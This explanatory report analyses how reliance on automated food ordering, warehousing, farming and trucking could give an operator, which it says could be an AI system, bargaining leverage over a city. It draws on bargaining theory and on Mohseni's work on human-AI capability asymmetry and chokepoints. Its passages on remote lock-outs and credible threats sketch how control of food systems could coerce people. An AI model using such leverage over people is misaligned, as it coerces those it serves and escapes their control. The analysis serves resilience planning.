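# How dependence on automated food and logistics systems could shift bargaining power

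## How food reaches people and which steps machines now run

An automated food system is a set of machines and software that grows, stores, allocates, moves or delivers food with little human work. Its operator is whoever runs it and could stop it. That is usually a company, but a government, an intruder or an AI system could be one too. Most people in rich countries grow almost none of what they eat. They depend on a long chain of farms, factories, warehouses and trucking companies, which rely more on automated systems each year. This dependence may give an operator bargaining power (also called leverage), which is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal.

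How much automation could shift bargaining power depends first on how much of the food chain machines actually run, and in late 2026 that varies a great deal from step to step. A chilled chicken passes through most of the steps. Farmers grow corn and soybeans for its feed, a poultry farm raises it, a plant slaughters and cuts it, a cold store holds it, software assigns it to a shop, a warehouse assembles the shop's order, and a truck delivers it. Most measurements of these steps come from the United States.

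### On the farm and in the plant

The most widespread automation on crop farms is autosteering, in which satellite positioning keeps a tractor or harvester on its line while a person sits in the cab. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*, 52 percent of midsize farms and 70 percent of large crop farms used it in 2023. The share on small farms was 9 percent, according to the trade news site Agriculture Dive. The Economic Research Service found that farmers were already using autosteering on 58.4 percent of the acres planted to corn in 2016 and 54.5 percent of soybean acres in 2018.

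Driverless tractors are much rarer. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Quint Pottinger, who farms 2,000 acres in Kentucky, became the first American farmer to plant an entire crop without a driver. Three years of drought had forced the family to cut staff and equipment, and Pottinger turned to a driverless kit on a smaller tractor as a last way to save money. A text message turns on the tractor's computer at about 5:30 in the morning. Pottinger then checks the cameras and starts the tractor, which plants until around midnight. A person still drives the combine at harvest.

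Large farms may be no further along. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that U.S. Sugar, which grows cane on 255,000 acres in Florida, has five driverless tractors. The company describes this as the largest driverless fleet in commercial use in the American sugar industry. The tractors prepare and cultivate land around the clock, with one person at a central station overseeing several of them. The company expects to take about ten years to spread the technology across its land. The equipment maker John Deere aims to make the whole production cycle for corn and soybeans autonomous by 2030. Its camera-guided sprayer, which detects weeds and sprays only where they grow, covered five million acres in 2025, according to TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm*. The sprayer automates the choice of which plants to spray, but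 a person usually still drives it.

The birds live in sheds where feed lines, drinkers and fans run on automatic controls and a farmer walks through to check on them. Some dairies have gone further, with robots that attach the milking cups to a cow without a person present. The USDA Economic Research Service (2026) found that American dairies steadily took up technologies for milking, breeding and record-keeping between 2000 and 2021, but that the use of milking robots differed widely by region and herd size. According to Agriculture Dive, the use of these robots remains low on farms of every size. Of the farms with robotic milking, 77 percent named saved labour time as a reason for buying it, compared with half of the farms with autosteering, according to Informa Markets' *USDA: Precision technology adoption higher in crops than livestock*. A farmer can often put off planting for a day or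 two, but cows need milking every day, and a dairy that bought robots because it could not find milkers will have trouble finding them when the robots stop.

Poultry plants have automated some steps and still rely on people for others. Machines pluck, gut and chill the carcasses. An industry source in The National Provisioner, a meat trade magazine, says these steps are easy to automate, while deboning, packaging and handling birds before plucking are hard. In March 2026 most automated lines still relied on people to lift slippery chickens onto moving shackles, according to Food Processing's *AI-powered robotic advances for chicken processing* (2026). Researchers at the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station have built ChicGrasp, a two-jawed research gripper that learns the movement by imitating human workers. People also do the deboning by hand. ASME's *AI Robotic Automation Key to Poultry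 Processing Evolution* describes them standing for eight to ten hours in refrigerator-like cold, deboning about 35 to 40 chickens a minute, in a job that half or more of the workforce leaves each year. Such a plant depends equally on its machines and its people, because the deboners soon run out of work when the plucking line stops, and the line has no birds to process unless people hang them.

From the chiller onwards, the chicken has to stay at about 4 °C or below, and it keeps for only days. Refrigeration is probably the step that people handed over to machines earliest and most completely. Compressors and thermostats hold the temperature. People load the racks and repair the equipment, but no amount of extra labour could keep the chicken cold if a compressor failed. Dependence on machines for food is therefore much older than AI, and for most of that time the machines were simple and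 their owners could run them without anyone's permission. The newer dependence is on software that connects thousands of sites and that a distant party can change.

### Ordering, picking and driving

Such software now works out, at many large chains, which shop gets the chicken. Demand forecasting estimates how many packs each shop will sell. Automatic ordering, which the trade calls replenishment, turns the estimate into a quantity. In its simplest form the calculation is:

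order = expected sales until the following delivery + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock already on its way

A shop that expects to sell 40 packs of chicken and wants 10 in reserve will order 23 if it has 15 on the shelf and 12 on a truck. Nobody in the shop has to check the shelf for this to work, provided the stock record is right. If the record shows 35 packs when there are really 15, the order falls to 3 and the shelf soon empties, even if the warehouse is full.

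Real systems use much more data. Walmart, the largest American retailer, feeds forecasts directly into stock and price signals so that shops can adjust their orders before a gap appears, according to Food Trade News' *The Real AI Story in Grocery Is Happening in Forecasting* (2026). Kroger's data science arm uses loyalty-card records and customers' responses to promotions. The discount chain Dollar General has extended automatic ordering of fresh produce to more than 7,000 shops, writes Austin White-Gaynor of Crisp, a firm that sells retail software. Albertsons, another large grocer, also uses software to match the volume of incoming shipments to the staff available to receive and shelve them, according to Retail Gazette's *Realistically, where is AI actually transforming the retail supply chain?* This software helps decide how much arrives and when, though people still do the lifting.

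These are the biggest chains, and a software vendor has reason to emphasize its successes. Himango (2026), in *From Instinct to Algorithms*, complains that grocers still rely on human ordering and an earlier generation's decision-making habits. But the article urges the industry to adopt AI, so it is slanted toward understating current automation. Automatic ordering seems to be normal at some very large retailers but far from universal across the trade.

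The order then goes to a warehouse. In an automated distribution centre, machines typically take cases off incoming pallets, store them, and restack them in the sequence a shop needs, while people unload awkward goods, clear jams and make repairs. Walmart (2025) reported in November that more than 60 percent of its US shops received some freight from such centres. A shop counts towards that figure even if it receives only one pallet a week from an automated centre, so the share of goods that machines handle could be much lower.

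Driverless trucks carry very little of the food, despite getting much of the publicity. Aurora, the leading American developer, supplies the sensors and software that drive the truck and charges the owner an ongoing fee. Its clearest food contract is with McLane, a distributor to restaurant chains and convenience stores. In a pilot that began in 2023, with people in the cabs to supervise, the system drove more than 280,000 miles in Texas and delivered 1,400 loads, all on time according to Aurora. In May 2026 the two companies agreed to begin hauls between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board. McLane's own drivers still take the goods from the distribution centre to the restaurant. Aurora (2026) also reported supervised autonomous deliveries for the berry company Driscoll's between Dallas and Laredo.

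The fleet behind these announcements is tiny. *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Aurora had 30 trucks early in 2026, ten of them fully driverless, and expected to pass 200 by the end of the year. By early December it had just over 20 driverless trucks built or in service and planned to add 20 a week, according to the investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). At that pace, it would end the year at roughly half its target. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts American road freight at more than 30 million tons a day. If 20 trucks each carried a full load of about 20 tons twice a day, they would move 800 tons, or about three tons in every 100,000, and most of that freight would not be food.

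Several things have held driverless trucks back. A heavy truck needs a long distance to stop, and a breakdown on a highway can block several lanes, with no one aboard to set out warning flares. Paxton lists companies that closed, sold up or left the highway business. Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless running in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, though Aurora says its newer software copes with rain, fog and heavy wind. Other firms in the chain also have a say. Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had observers put back in the cabs within weeks of the first driverless runs in 2025, and its chief executive said in July 2026 that it did not plan to remove them yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the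 truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

The last stretch, from shop to kitchen, is mostly human as well. In most shops employees fill the shelves, and customers carry the chicken home. Online ordering has not removed the need for shop workers, since many orders are still filled from shops. Walmart said in November 2026 that its shops filled more than 80 percent of its US online orders, according to Associated Press' *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time*. Shops are laid out for people walking along aisles, so it is harder for machines to pick goods there than in a warehouse built for them. Small wheeled robots carry groceries and meals over short distances in some towns and on university campuses, but they have not replaced couriers with vans or bicycles.

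### Food that software cannot release

Between the farm gate and the shop, machines have taken over decisions about food faster than they have taken over handling it. Automatic ordering at a single discount chain covers more than 7,000 shops, while driverless trucks number in the tens and a robot that can hang a chicken is still in the laboratory. The reason is partly technical. An ordering program needs sales records and a network connection, and once it works in one shop, the retailer can copy it to others at little cost. A gripper has to cope with a wet, limp carcass, and every plant needs its own grippers. On farms the pattern is partly reversed, since autosteering took over a physical task while farmers continued to choose what to plant and when to sell.

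Control over automated decisions may matter more for bargaining power than control over automated physical work. A party that controls a retail chain's ordering software can affect every shop in the chain without owning a truck or employing a warehouse picker.

Control of information can put food out of reach even when it is already in the building. Each pack of chicken travels with data: a product code, a batch number, a use-by date, a temperature history, an owner and a destination. Staff and machines check these data at each handover. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that food security has become partly a question of authorisation. If a digital system cannot confirm a shipment, he argues, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute it, which makes the food unusable in practice. In the failure he sketches, drivers wait beside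 loaded trucks because the release codes do not work. Within days the stock records no longer match the shelves, and after about 72 hours people have to intervene manually, often with no paper procedure left to follow.

Alzuhair offers that sequence as a stress test, not a prediction, and the 72 hours is an estimate not based on measurement. The examples are better evidence. When ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays) hit the meat company JBS in 2021, plants stopped even though the animals, staff and buildings were all there. Attacks on American grocery distributors delayed deliveries of goods that were in stock. The attacks on European supermarkets in October and November 2026 are also relevant.

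Whether food can still be sold when data are missing depends on the data and the food. European Union food law requires a business to know who supplied a food and which businesses it then supplied, but paper records can satisfy that rule. A shop whose tills are down can take cash for a chicken with an intact label and reconstruct its accounts later. If the temperature history of a pallet of chilled meat is lost, however, the seller may be unable to show that the meat stayed cold and may have to throw it away. Losing the same records would do little harm to a seller of tinned beans. Chilled food is therefore the most exposed, because sellers need its records most and have the least time to recover them.

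### What full outsourcing would mean

A food system is fully outsourced when people cannot carry out any step of it at scale, meaning in the quantities that normally feed the population, without the operator's system. This depends on what people could do if they had to, so counting machines can give a different answer. Pottinger's tractor plants by itself, but planting in Kentucky is not outsourced as long as farmers have tractors with seats and know how to drive them. Ordering can be outsourced even in a chain where workers move every case by hand, if staff cannot work out what thousands of shops need by the morning without the operator's system.

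By this standard, present food systems are far from full outsourcing. People hang and debone the chickens, drive the combines and nearly all the trucks, stock the shelves, and fill most of the largest American retailer's online orders. Refrigeration meets the definition for chilled food, though many owners run their own equipment and a household can eat dry and tinned goods instead. Automatic ordering may come close to meeting it in the largest chains, depending on whether they have kept manual procedures and the staff who know them. There is also no single operator, since Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons plan their stock separately and a failure at one leaves the others open. Companies plan to automate more. Deere's target for corn and soybeans and Aurora's aim of 30,000 driverless trucks are both set for 2030, but Aurora's progress in 2026 is a reason to discount such dates.

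The fear of complete dependence on machines predates this equipment. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air and conversation at the press of a button. They have lost the strength and the wish to live on the surface, and no one understands the Machine as a whole. When the Machine and its repair system fail, the inhabitants die. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a related essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. It quotes a passage suggesting that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have to accept the machines' decisions, because switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy condemned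 the crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer. Forster's Machine wears out, and in the passage Joy quotes, people give up control gradually without anyone demanding it, so neither text describes a bargain.

For an operator to extract concessions, more has to be true than that people rely on machines. Five claims have to hold for the same people at the same time, and the failure of any one of them would weaken the operator's position or remove it:

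1. People depend on the automated system for food that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. They cannot hold out. The food in homes, shops and warehouses runs down before the stoppage ends.
3. They have no alternative, whether another supplier or a fallback, meaning a way to keep food moving without the system, such as paper orders, manual picking or human drivers.
4. Someone can withhold the food deliberately and can also restore it. A breakdown that nobody is able to end gives nobody anything to trade.
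5. That party gains from withholding, after subtracting the sales it loses and whatever customers, courts and governments do in return.

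## When dependence gives the supplier bargaining power

People can need food badly without depending on any particular supplier. In the sociological paper *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship, so calling a company powerful means little without saying over whom. In Emerson's account, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the expense and effort of switching. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A.

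A household that buys all its food at one supermarket needs the food, but it depends little on that shop if there are three others on the same road. It would depend heavily on the shop if it were the only one in a remote village.

The shop also depends on its customers. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the "power advantage." When their power is equal, neither side has an advantage, though each may still be able to make the other do a great deal. Power can also go unnoticed for years, because it shows only when one side demands something the other does not want to give. A long record of reliable deliveries is therefore weak evidence that a supplier has no power over its customers.

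Emerson expected lopsided relationships to be unstable. The stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker party then looks for ways to reduce it. The theory allows four of these balancing operations:

1. The weaker party comes to want the thing less.
2. The weaker party finds other sources. Home builders who all depend on one lender, in Emerson's example, are ready to welcome a new one.
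3. The stronger party comes to want more from the weaker one, which might offer it status or money.
4. The stronger party loses its alternatives, usually because the weaker parties join together, as workers do in a union.

People can switch from chilled chicken to beans, but they still have to eat, so most practical remedies for dependence on food suppliers build on the last three operations. Emerson also described getting used to the demands, which leaves the imbalance in place. A city that gets used to a high food bill may resent it less, but it is just as exposed to the next increase.

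### How the two sides divide the gain

Emerson's theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Bargaining theory gives sizes, but only under strong assumptions. The mathematician John Nash published the best-known solution in 1950. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what each side is left with if there is no deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that Nash assumed both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and able to compare accurately how much they want different things.

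Take an invented city that buys its food through a single operator. A month's supply is worth V = 100 to the city and costs the operator C = 20 to provide. At a price p, the city comes out with 100 − p and the operator with p − 20. Nash's solution is the price that makes this product as large as possible:

(V − p − d(city)) × (p − C − d(operator))

Here d(city) and d(operator) are the disagreement payoffs. A higher price moves money from the first bracket to the second, but their sum stays the same. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so both sides gain the same amount from the deal. Setting the brackets equal gives the price:

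price = (V − d(city) + C + d(operator)) / 2

| Situation | d(city) | d(operator) | Price | City ends with | Operator ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city has a fallback worth 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| The city's fallback is worth nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| A stoppage would cost the city 300 | −300 | 0 | 210 | −110 | 190 |
| The fallback is worth nothing and a stoppage would cost the operator 40 | 0 | −40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

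A fallback worth 60 means that the city would still get 60 of its usual 100, after costs, without the operator's system. If the city lets this fallback disappear, the price doubles from 30 to 60, even though the food and the cost of supplying it haven't changed.

The city pays 210 for food worth only 100 because it is also paying to avoid the other harm a stoppage can do, such as closed hospitals and looted shops. It ends the month at −110, which is still better than −300.

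Each unit the city would lose in a stoppage raises the price by half a unit, and each unit the operator would lose lowers it by half a unit. If both would lose 300, the price would again be 60, the same as if neither would lose anything. This is Emerson's balanced relationship, but it is dangerous because a failure to agree would be a disaster for both.

The city may prefer a deal to no deal and still be worse off than before it had an operator. Mohseni (2026) makes this point about people and AI systems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees a party its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, but that payoff can fall below what the party had before the two sides met. Suppose the city got 60 a month when it fed itself by older methods. It gets 70 when it first signs with the operator, so automation has made it better off.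 If the older methods then vanish and a stoppage would cost 300, the city gets −110 under an agreement that both sides accept peacefully.

The split in the table is even because both sides are assumed to be equally skilled at bargaining. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's solution in which one side can have more bargaining power for other reasons, such as speed or the ability to commit itself. If the operator could take three quarters of the gain, the price with no fallback would be 80, not 60.

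### Who can afford to wait

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation itself, which Nash's solution leaves out, as a series of offers. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one period later. This can continue forever. A deal loses value with each period of delay, at a rate set by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal reached one period later is worth 90 percent of the same deal now.

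Suppose the operator makes the first offer and keeps a share x of the gain. If the city refuses, it can make an offer the next day and keep a share y. Waiting for y is worth δ(city) × y to the city today, where δ(city) is its discount factor. The operator has to offer the city exactly that much, so x = 1 − δ(city) × y. The same reasoning applied to the city's offer gives y = 1 − δ(operator) × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives Rubinstein's formula:

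operator's share = (1 − δ(city)) / (1 − δ(operator) × δ(city))

With no fallback, the gain to divide is 80. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the operator gets about 53 percent of it and the price is about 62. If the operator is more patient, with a factor of 0.99, while the city stays at 0.9, the operator's share rises to about 92 percent and the price to about 93. Going first makes little difference here, because the operator would still get about 91 percent if the city made the opening offer.

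Rubinstein also worked out a version in which each day of dispute costs each side a fixed amount, and the split is more lopsided. Suppose the operator makes the first offer. If a day costs the operator 5 and the city 6, the operator takes the entire gain of 80. If a day costs the operator 6 and the city 5, the operator gets only 5. A difference of 1 is unlikely to change the outcome of a real negotiation so much, but both versions favour the side that waiting hurts less.

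A fixed discount factor is a poor description of a city in a food stoppage, because waiting does little harm while cupboards are full and great harm once they are empty. The city's patience depends on its holding time, meaning how long people can last given their stocks, rationing and whatever the fallback supplies. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, points out that the side that needs the deal more is not always in the greater hurry. For the first few days, an operator with warehouses full of chilled meat may be more impatient than a city living on tinned food.

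In the discounting version, the two sides agree at once. The city makes concessions because of the harm a stoppage would do, so no stoppage takes place. Theorists usually explain why real disputes drag on by dropping the assumption that each side knows the other's position. A city that does not know how much the operator would lose in a stoppage may refuse an offer it should have accepted, and an operator that underestimates the city's stocks may demand too much.

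People also refuse offers because they find them unfair. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome, and that players were somewhat biased toward refusing unequal offers. A city might therefore refuse a price of 93 that the theory predicts it would accept, though the players, unlike the city's residents, did not risk going hungry by refusing.

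### Food during the dispute and a deal elsewhere

Two kinds of alternative can help the city. Food that it can live on while the dispute continues raises its disagreement payoff. An outside option is what it would get by ending the negotiation and switching to another supplier or method. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates the difference with the sale of a house. A seller who still lives in the house benefits from it throughout the negotiation, but gets nothing from a second buyer's offer until they break off talks with the first.

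Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this distinction to Nash's formula. They showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to agree becomes very small, provided the right disagreement payoff is used. When impatience drives the two sides to agree, that payoff is what each receives while they are still bargaining. In a strike, for example, it is the workers' strike pay and the firm's earnings during the strike. An outside option sets a minimum rather than entering the formula, so it changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would have got anyway.

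In the city's case, suppose the fallback is worth nothing and the price is 60, which leaves the city with 40. A second operator then offers a contract that would leave it with 35. The first operator knows the city would be foolish to accept, so the price stays at 60. If the rival contract would leave the city with 50, the first operator has to match it, and the price falls to 50. Unlike the rival contract worth 35, food worth 35 that the city can eat during the dispute goes into the formula and lowers the price to 42.5.

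Laboratory evidence supports the distinction. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested whether people bargain as if an outside option were a disagreement payoff. They found that predictions were more accurate when they excluded outside options that a bargainer would not take up. Wickelgren reports that the subjects were London School of Economics students with no training in bargaining theory.

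A rival food operator that needs three months to connect the city's shops is of little use if the city can last only two weeks without its current supplier. Stored food can feed people during the switch, which can also make the rival's offer a realistic alternative when the city bargains with its current supplier.

### Asking for something other than money

So far the operator has asked only for a higher price. The greater worry is often that it might demand a political concession, such as a change in the law, the end of an investigation or a say in how the city governs itself. Wagner argued, about trade between states, that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence. The stronger side can already use its advantage to get more money, so it will ask for a political concession only if trading money for the concession leaves both sides better off than bargaining over money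 alone.

Suppose the operator wants the city to drop a safety inspection. Dropping it would cost the city 10 and be worth 15 to the operator. The operator could cut its price by 12 in exchange, leaving the city 2 better off and itself 3 better off. If the concession were worth only 5 to the operator, it would rather have the money. This is true whether the price started at 30 or at 210. Wagner argues that dependence affects how much the operator can take in total, and that the two sides' valuations determine whether it takes part of that as political concessions.

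The argument is less reassuring for an operator that has not been charging all it could. If it charges 30 to win customers when it could charge 60, it can use the other 30 of its bargaining power to make a political demand. A legal limit on prices could have a similar effect, since it stops the operator from charging more but not from demanding other concessions. A hostile government that got control of the system might not want money.

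Wagner's model also leaves out gradual change. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) modelled trade between states that can become dependent on each other over time. In their model, economic dependence does give leverage in political disputes, which can create incentives for war. Shifts in dependence are necessary but not sufficient for war in the model, because careful economic policy can anticipate the problem.

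The city faces a peaceful version of the same problem. It signs its first contract while its fallback is worth 60, and pays 30. Over the following years, staff retire, the warehouse removes its manual racking, and the fallback becomes worthless. At renewal, the operator asks for 60. Even if it had promised to keep the price at 30, it would gain by breaking that promise once the city had no alternative. In Mohseni's general account, a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker party may stop the process while it still can, even when both would have gained from continuing under a reliable promise. A long contract signed early can solve this if courts can still enforce it once the city depends on the operator for food.

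### Why farmers rarely dictate terms

A strong objection to all this is that everyone has depended on farmers for thousands of years, yet farmers seldom dictate terms. Farms received 11.8 cents of every dollar Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, down from 12.1 cents the year before, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farms received 11.8 cents per dollar spent on domestically produced food* (2026). The rest paid for transporting, processing and selling the food. A low share does not prove weak bargaining power, since processing and cooking also cost money, and the long decline comes partly from people eating more restaurant meals. But one would expect a higher share if farmers could set their own prices.

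People depend on farming without depending on any particular farmer. If one farmer asks twice the usual price for corn, the buyer goes to another. In Emerson's terms, the corn is easily available outside that one relationship, so the farmer has almost no power even though the buyer needs corn badly.

The same thing happens in the city when a second operator arrives with the same costs. If the first asks 60, the second can offer 55 and take the whole contract. The first then offers 50, and so on, until the price is close to 20, where neither makes a profit. A month without food would still cost the city 300, but neither operator can cause such a month alone.

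Mohseni proves a general version of this under the heading "Leverage requires a chokepoint". A chokepoint is a step through which so much supply passes that stopping it stops much of the rest. In Mohseni's model, people are the suppliers and an AI system is the buyer. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. The price war between the two operators protects the city only to the extent that each has spare capacity to replace the other, which the number of companies doesn't measure. If each could supply only 60 percent of the city, the departure of either would leave 40 percent without food, so both would have some leverage.

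Farmers often face the opposite situation, with many sellers and few buyers. Sexton (2012) argues that probably no agricultural market fits the textbook picture of perfect competition, partly because food manufacturing and grocery retailing have become so concentrated. The OECD describes a common concern that farmers are in a structurally weak position against processors and retailers. Brorsen, Saitone and Sexton (2016) note in *Thin Markets Raise Concerns* that processors have to cover farmers' long-run costs if they want a stable supply, which limits how low buyers can push prices. In the city example, that limit is the cost of 20.

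Farmers could escape this position by withholding their products together, which is Emerson's fourth balancing operation, and American farmers have tried it several times. The Farmers' Holiday Association, which Iowa farmers formed in 1932, blockaded Sioux City to keep goods from reaching the market. In 1933 it attempted a nationwide withholding action, which failed because dairy and corn farmers disagreed, according to Iowa State University Library's *Farmers' Holiday*. Dairy farmers would have lost more by holding out, since a farmer can store corn for months but has to pour unsold milk away. The movement still blocked many foreclosures and forced legislators to pay attention.

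The National Farmers Organization (NFO) tried again in the 1960s. Its 1964 action lasted 43 days and covered 23 states. Farmers outside the organisation kept selling, so members had to stop them physically. They turned back eleven cattle trucks on a Minnesota highway and blocked the hog chutes at the South St. Paul stockyards with 35 of their trucks. The Minnesota Historical Society's *NFO Holding Actions in Minnesota* also records reports of gunshots, cut fences and apparent arson by both sides. After a truck driver ran over and killed two members in Wisconsin, police in Minnesota began escorting the trucks. A milk action in March 1967 ended after fifteen days, when the federal government brought an antitrust suit and a court issued a restraining order, according to Iowa State University Library's *NFO Holding Actions*.

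Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes a similar point about medieval peasants, who grew all the food but were too poor, illiterate and scattered to coordinate.

The farmer objection defeats the simple claim that whoever feeds people has power over them. How much power the operators of automated systems would have depends on how those systems are organised. The NFO had to persuade thousands of independent farmers to hold out and then police the ones who refused, whereas whoever controls a large chain's ordering software has no members to persuade. But a single grocery chain competes with other chains, as farmers do with each other. The greater danger would be software or equipment that many competing chains share, because one party could stop them all even though the shops would look like separate suppliers. Courts could still intervene, as they did against the milk farmers in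 1967.

### Six conditions for leverage

An operator needs more than customers who rely on it and have nowhere else to go. The city example and the farm strikes show that control also has to be concentrated and the threat believable, which brings the conditions to six:

1. Need: a stoppage that would cost the city 300 raises the price from 60 to 210.
2. No alternative: a fallback worth 60 cuts the price from 60 to 30, and an outside option cuts it only if it beats the deal.
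3. Concentrated control: one party, or a group that can act as one, controls more of the supply than the others could replace. A second operator able to serve the whole city pushes the price towards 20.
4. Ability to withhold the supply and then restore it.
5. A credible threat: the buyer believes that the party would carry out the stoppage.
6. Less to lose: the stoppage would hurt the supplier less than the buyer. A loss of 40 to the operator cuts the price from 60 to 40.

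Farmers as a whole easily meet the first condition. They usually fail the third, and the NFO's roadblocks show how hard they found the fourth. A supplier that fails only the sixth has no advantage over the buyer, but it may still get a reasonable price, since two sides that would lose equally without a deal split the gain evenly.

The supplier has to be able to restart the supply, because a threat it can carry out only once is worth less. Wickelgren explains this with a simplified version of an American court case, in which a mining company had promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. Restoring it would cost the company $30,000 and be worth $8,000 to the farmer. If they split the difference, the company would pay $19,000 to be released from its promise. Wickelgren argues that the company only has to offer $8,000, because once the soil is back the farmer has nothing left to trade.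 A coal seller with a contract to deliver every month is in a better position than the farmer, because if a court orders the buyer to keep taking the coal, the seller keeps earning its profit while the two negotiate an end to the contract.

An operator that destroys its own ordering system has used up its threat, like the farmer. In a lock-out, the operator remotely disables equipment or software, or refuses access to it, while the physical goods stay intact. This works more like the monthly coal, because the operator can keep the system off during talks and turn it back on when the city pays. Remote control of software may therefore be a better bargaining tool than the ability to wreck a warehouse, even though wrecking it would do more damage.

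Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a bargainer can dismiss a threat unless the other side would gain by carrying it out. Suppose the operator is still paid 30 a month under an old contract, the city's fallback has become worthless, and stopping service for a month would cost the operator 40 on top of its usual profit of 10. The formula gives a new price of 40. Forcing that price with a one-month stoppage would cost the operator 50 and bring in 10 more each month afterwards, so it would take five months to break even. The threat is believable if the city would be stuck with the operator for years, but much less so if the city could sign with a rival within a few months.

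The operator could make the threat more believable by making it harder for itself to back down, for example with software that cuts off service automatically when a customer refuses the new price. Such commitments are hard to make, because the operator can usually find a way to override them and the city knows it. An intruder who has locked a company's ordering system can make a believable threat more easily, because the intruder has no sales to lose while the shelves are empty and so loses very little from a long stoppage.

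## How long stocks last and how a stoppage spreads

The invented city's loss of 300 comes only when food runs short, so an operator's bargaining power depends on how soon that happens. A simple formula gives a rough holding time:

holding time = stock cover / (consumption rate − remaining supply rate)

Stock cover is the number of days of normal consumption that stored food would last. Both rates are shares of normal, so a supply rate of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the usual food still arrives. For a city with five days of stock, the formula gives these results:

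| Situation | Consumption or purchases | Supply still arriving | Days until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Some supply continues | 100% | 30% | 7.1 |
| The city rations food | 70% | 30% | 12.5 |
| Shoppers panic | 150% | 30% | 4.2 |
| The city rations food and improves its fallback | 70% | 50% | 25.0 |

How long a given stock lasts depends only on the gap between the ration and the incoming supply. As the gap narrows, each extra unit of supply adds more days than the last, and once supply matches the ration, the stock stops shrinking. A fallback that replaced only 70 percent of the automated system's supply would therefore keep the stock from running out, as long as that covered the ration, people accepted the ration, and someone could enforce it.

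Panic buying empties the shops early but doesn't reduce the city's total supply of food. In the table, shoppers clear the shelves after 4.2 days, but by then they have about two days' worth of extra food at home. If they shared it evenly, the city's food would still last 7.1 days. Because they would not, the people who reached the shops late would go hungry first.

The formula also leaves out spoilage. In a power cut, chilled food goes bad, so the true stock cover falls every day even if nobody eats anything.

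A breakdown causes a shortage only if the repair takes longer than the holding time. With a holding time of 7.1 days, a three-day repair would be an inconvenience, but a ten-day repair would leave the city with 30 percent of its usual food for almost three days. In a lock-out, the operator decides when to restore the system, so the normal repair time doesn't predict how long the stoppage will last. The city then needs enough food to last until it can connect another supplier, start its fallback or get a court order that the operator obeys.

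### Food in homes, shops and warehouses

The best recent figures on household food stocks come from surveys. In a 2025 British government survey, 66 percent of respondents said they had enough non-perishable, no-cook food to last their household about three days, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Yet 51 percent described their household as slightly prepared or not at all prepared for an emergency. In *Stockpiling*, Germany's civil protection office (BBK) advises people to keep ten days of food and drink, but only one in three Germans is ready for a supply failure, according to Table.Media's *Federal Office for Civil Protection recommends stocks for 10 days* (2025). In Belgium, YouGov found that most households with emergency supplies could manage for three to seven days.

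These surveys probably understate how much food people have. Many households also keep rice, flour and pasta, which they can eat if they have water and a working cooker. Most people could still cook after a failure of ordering software, but many could not after a power cut.

Some households would run out of food well before the average household did. Suppose the 66 percent in the British survey have food for seven days and everyone else has food for one. The average is about five days, but a third of households have no food left on the second day. The poorest are likely to be among them, since the British food ministry, Defra, recognises that a household's ability to prepare depends on its income and storage space. They also have the least money to spend when others start panic buying. A city government would probably come under pressure to settle when the first households ran out.

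Some people lose access to food even when the shops have plenty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Defra spent £200 million (about £43 a box) delivering 4.7 million food boxes to clinically vulnerable people in England who were staying at home.

British shops hold little stock to add to what households keep at home. *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025) describes how Tesco and then other large retailers replaced the storerooms behind their shops with computerised deliveries. In this just-in-time system, goods arrive shortly before customers buy them. This saves money on storage, but a shop soon runs low when deliveries stop.

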